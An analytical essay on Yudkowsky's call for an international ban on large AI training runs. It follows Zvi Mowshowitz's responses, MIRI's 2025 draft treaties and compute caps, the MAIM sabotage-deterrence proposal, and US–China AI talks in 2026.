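Like Yudkowsky, Zvi would have asked for an international agreement banning sufficiently large training runs. But even if he had fully shared Yudkowsky's beliefs, he would have left out the two most quoted sentences, presumably those about the airstrike and the nuclear exchange. He accepted that this would have made the article less stark and explicit, and he didn't claim that Yudkowsky was wrong to include them.

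Zvi was more critical of what Yudkowsky did afterwards. People online kept asking Yudkowsky extreme hypothetical questions, and he kept answering. Yudkowsky joked that he would lose all his magic powers if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. Zvi thought at least two of the answers were wrong and unwise to give, even on Yudkowsky's own view of the risk. He thought some others were correct but that Yudkowsky shouldn't have posted them, or should have worded them differently. Zvi didn't say which two he thought were wrong, and he deliberately didn't quote the worst answers, though he told readers they would find the most important ones by following the links in his post.

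Zvi argued that people design some of these questions to extract a damaging quotation. He compared Yudkowsky to the developers of ChatGPT, whose users look for its worst outputs. He wrote that no human would look good either if the whole internet could question copies of them without limit. Zvi would have ignored many of the questions, often without saying so.

That is sensible advice, but he didn't discuss the risk that if you answer some hypotheticals and ignore others, people will start to treat your silence as an answer. His advice is also slightly at odds with his reply to Cowen about hiding one's true beliefs, though declining to answer isn't lying.

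Zvi credited Yudkowsky for his candor. He thought the time had come for people to say what they believed about AI, even at some risk to their reputations. He admitted it was hard to know which bold statements had won attention and which had only caused trouble. His main evidence that boldness could work was a question asked at the White House.

The briefing took place on 30 March, the day after the article appeared, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). According to The Independent, the reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good, and she and several others laughed. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" he asked. She replied that the White House had seen the letter, probably the pause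 letter, and that its "comprehensive blueprint" had been in place since October. Zvi compared her response to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians fail to take an approaching comet seriously.

Doocy's question is better evidence for Zvi's version of the article than for Yudkowsky's. Doocy asked about extinction, and Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* connected his question with Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. Zvi would have kept both the prediction of extinction and the demand. Mentioning an airstrike may have helped make the article famous, but Doocy's question didn't depend on it.

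One reader of Zvi's post defended the airstrike sentence on different grounds. The reader argued that without it, critics would have asked why anyone should pass a law that nobody could realistically enforce. Somebody else would then have had to propose airstrikes, and perhaps nobody would have dared.

The reader was right that a worldwide ban needs a way to deal with countries that refuse it, but Yudkowsky could have given one without those two sentences. In his summary of the article, Zvi wrote that enforcement might require force to prevent oversized GPU clusters from existing. That wording keeps the threat and is much harder to turn into a headline.

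Yudkowsky's later example of a Russian datacenter, which Zvi repeated, was also a poor one to use in arguing for a treaty that both men wanted Russia to join. One reader thought it showed a Western bias, and a Russian reader preparing a translation changed "Russian" to "other country's" because it felt safer.

The two sentences may not have been the article's main weakness with ordinary readers. One forum commenter showed the article to four friends who didn't work on AI. One found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone, and another found the article overwrought and noticed missing links in the argument. Both still favored stronger safety measures. Four friends aren't a representative sample, but these two had noticed a real gap that rewording the airstrike passage wouldn't have filled. Zvi called the article clear and well written and didn't mention the gap.

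## The proposal restated as a treaty, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "It" in the title is superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. They still wanted a worldwide ban but were more specific than Yudkowsky had been in TIME about what governments would monitor and how they should treat a country that refused.

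Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several member countries could watch it. Nobody knows how much computation would be fatal, so they suggested a low limit. Anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 would have to accept monitoring. These are datacenter chips that cost around $30,000 each, so the rule wouldn't affect someone with a gaming computer. They would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, which the TIME article hadn't proposed.

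### Two draft treaties

The book's online supplement includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That November, MIRI's governance team published a similar text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a coalition led by the United States and China.

Both drafts would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers would have to report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and inspectors could stop it. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The largest known datacenter had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

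The cap is lower than the amount of computation developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵, starting with GPT-4. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted all the large clusters shut down, but the drafts would let them keep running existing models, including these, while inspectors checked that nobody was training new ones. That makes the treaty far less expensive than a full shutdown, and probably easier to win support for.

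One objection to the MIRI agreement in an online discussion was that it lacks an exit plan. Scher and colleagues do suggest some conditions for lifting the ban, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. These conditions are vague, but more than the TIME article offered.

### Enforcement

In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky proposed tracking chips and bombing a datacenter if necessary, with no steps in between. The treaty drafts add those steps. A member that suspects another can demand an explanation within five days, and the treaty's governing council can approve an inspection at short notice. Given credible evidence that a country is working toward superintelligence, members can restrict trade and assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. If that fails, they may sabotage the project, seize its chips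 or attack the facility.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. They would have to give their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others, and stop once the project stopped. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

This is a big improvement on the article, though the exception for emergencies may cover most cases, because a training run can finish in months and sanctions often take years to work. The review is also weak in the US–China version, where the council initially consists of the two countries most likely to carry out an attack. It decides unanimously, so each could presumably block a finding against itself. The supplement's council is better because it has 15 members and decides most things by majority.

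Both drafts allow attacks on countries that never joined. The supplement justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and treaty members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. But Article 51 is about armed attacks, and building a datacenter isn't one. The members' promise also can't bind the country they attack, so the old objection about non-signatories still applies.

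Yudkowsky and Soares expect few holdouts. In the supplement's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would no more want to build a superintelligence than to start a nuclear war, and that a leader who didn't believe in the danger would still hesitate to defy an alliance that included America, China and Russia. They accept that stopping a country that went ahead anyway may require military force, and that the country might respond with war. In the book, they return to Yudkowsky's 2023 example of a holdout with nuclear weapons and add that the allies should first offer it membership on equal terms.

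The draft's main recent precedent is the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no nuclear weapons, so the strike is poor evidence about a nuclear-armed outsider. The draft also cites Iran in arguing that countries should gather their chips in a few places. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, and Israel and the United States later struck both. The draft presents this as an advantage because chips in known places are easier to destroy, but a government deciding whether to join might well conclude that it should keep its chips scattered.

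### Why the cap has to fall

Yudkowsky had recognized in TIME that a fixed cap permits more capable models as better algorithms or data make training more efficient. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year. He gives an 80% chance that the yearly reduction is between 2× and 50×.

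If the rate is 10× a year and the cap stays at 10²⁴ operations, the gain after three years is 1,000×. A legal run could then produce a model that would have taken 10²⁷ operations when the treaty began, a hundred times the level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. The cap would have to fall to 10²¹ to permit only what it permitted at the start.

The limit on unmonitored clusters has the same problem. It is meant to make a large illegal run hopelessly slow. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The last column of this table shows how long the same chips would need, three years later, to match that two-year run.

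| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Cap needed to permit no more than at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 1.25 × 10²³ | 3 months |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10²¹ | 17 hours |
| 50× | 125,000× | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 minutes |

Scher and colleagues use the 3× rate, which comes from a study of models released up to 2023. A later post from the same team, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), found rates of 16× to 60× per year for models released between 2023 and 2025. If the later estimate is closer to the truth, the treaty would be much harder to maintain than it appears from the main text of the agreement.

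However, progress might slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency gains are large only in large training runs. In very small runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency may have improved only 20× over a decade. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from building bigger models, which the treaty would forbid. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop improving if computation stops growing.

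It also points out that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. Under a cap, they would presumably look for methods that suit small ones. They could also use existing powerful models to produce training data for smaller models, which can save a lot of computation. So the cap would have to fall, but nobody knows how fast.

To deal with this, the drafts let the treaty's technical staff lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, though the council has to approve the change after 30 days. In the US–China version, either government could therefore let an emergency cut expire. The drafts also restrict research that would make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction, but they think home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

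Research is much harder to inspect than a datacenter. The plan relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Monitoring is easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AIs could do the research themselves.

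Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to impose a halt before they decide they want one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it. If somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments will have to watch even small clusters, and they may never be able to verify that every copy is gone. This is a stronger version of Zvi's 2023 argument for controlling training.

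### Zvi's review of the book

Zvi recommended the book to everyone and agreed with most of it. He would change the title's claim to "if anyone builds it, everyone *probably* dies." He therefore thought building a superintelligence under anything like current conditions was very unwise.

Mowshowitz didn't endorse the ban. He wrote that he was "not as sold that there is no other way", and that he would say so if he changed his mind. He wanted governments to start preparing immediately, by developing the ability to agree on a treaty and enforce it, and by learning enough about AI to know whether they need one and when. He thought a unilateral pause "at this time would not help matters", and that the best solution was for everyone to coordinate so that nobody builds a superintelligence until we are in a much better position to do so.

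This is more cautious than his 2023 verdict, which strongly endorsed slowing or stopping very large training runs. AI had improved a great deal since then, which might have been expected to strengthen his support. He was probably more cautious partly because the proposal had become stricter. By 2025, it set a limit of eight GPUs and banned publishing some research. He first thought the eight-GPU limit sounded insane, but he treated the number as negotiable.

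Preparing now and deciding later is sensible if governments will recognize the moment to act. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will, because nobody knows at what point AI becomes lethal. Barnett argues that governments may also lose the option to act. Both points mean that waiting for clear evidence is risky, but neither refutes Zvi, who wanted the preparation to be urgent.

The book doesn't discuss whether monitoring is technically feasible. Zvi thought governments could monitor whatever hardware they chose to, if everyone involved wanted it to work. He didn't know how they would eventually handle consumer GPUs or training spread over many small sites, though he bet that they could find an answer. These are the cases that become dangerous as training gets more efficient, so he left the hardest part of monitoring open.

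Zvi also denied that the treaty would create a dystopia or a world government. He thought it would restrict people's practical freedom less than Britain's Online Safety Act, which he criticized for making people prove their age online. One commenter objected that he gave no support for this claim. Zvi may be right about most people, who would hardly notice the treaty, but AI researchers certainly would. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralize AI infrastructure, though they think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

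Zvi remained optimistic about China. He saw many signs that Beijing was open to coordination and thought the United States was the biggest obstacle to a deal.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Six months before the book came out, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued against relying on a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. Without verification, each country would suspect the others of secret work and continue its own, and without a threat of force, countries would break their promises.

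Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the MIRI drafts, which contain both verification and a threat of force. The point about militaries still applies, because a general who wants an AI that can break into enemy networks has a reason to hide a project. Scher and colleagues concede that a secret state project could defeat their agreement.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang preferred deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tries to dominate the others with a superintelligence, or risks losing control of it, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then have insiders, some of them under threat, tamper with the model or its training data. They would then move to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally to physical attacks on the datacenter, which the three men thought would probably be unnecessary. Since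 each country knows its rivals can do this, none should expect to finish such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this was already the default situation and wanted governments to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing not to fortify their datacenters.

Two years after the uproar over Yudkowsky's TIME article, the former head of Google co-wrote a strategy that included possible attacks on datacenters. Unlike a member of Yudkowsky's coalition, a country under MAIM can keep developing its own AI while sabotaging its rival's, so the rival has good reason to suspect a power grab.

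Zvi's reply, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, was skeptical. For deterrence to work, each country has to believe that superintelligence is close, that a rival will act to stop it, and that the rival will either succeed or start a total war. He noted that North Korea had correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear program. He doubted that sabotage would gain more than a few months, and thought firing missiles at many datacenters would probably lead to full-scale war. He still wanted governments to have the plan ready. He wrote that a moratorium would be great but very hard to coordinate.

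His North Korean example also counts against the treaty, which ultimately depends on the same kind of threat. The treaty has some advantages, since its members would announce their intentions in advance and get better evidence from inspectors. But a holdout could still gamble that the members were bluffing, a risk Zvi paid much less attention to in 2023.

MAIM could also become more violent over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks will be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

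### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that they reached no binding agreement on AI. They planned to continue a dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would not change the regulation of advanced AI.

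Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish such guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The word is confusing because the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government had explained how this would work when Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) appeared a week later.

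None of this limits training. The military understanding covers how armed forces use existing AI, so a country could honor it completely while training a model of any size.

The talks resemble the early part of the path that MIRI laid out in May. That path starts with modest promises, such as not using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and with each country tracking its own chips. The next steps are secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. The two countries negotiate verifiable limits only after that. By December 2026, they had agreed to set up a channel but had announced no advance notice of training runs and no shared system for tracking chips.

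Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. MIRI's plan includes export controls too, but mainly for countries that stay outside the agreement. Using them against China, whose signature matters most, will add to the distrust that a Chinese commenter described under Zvi's 2023 post.
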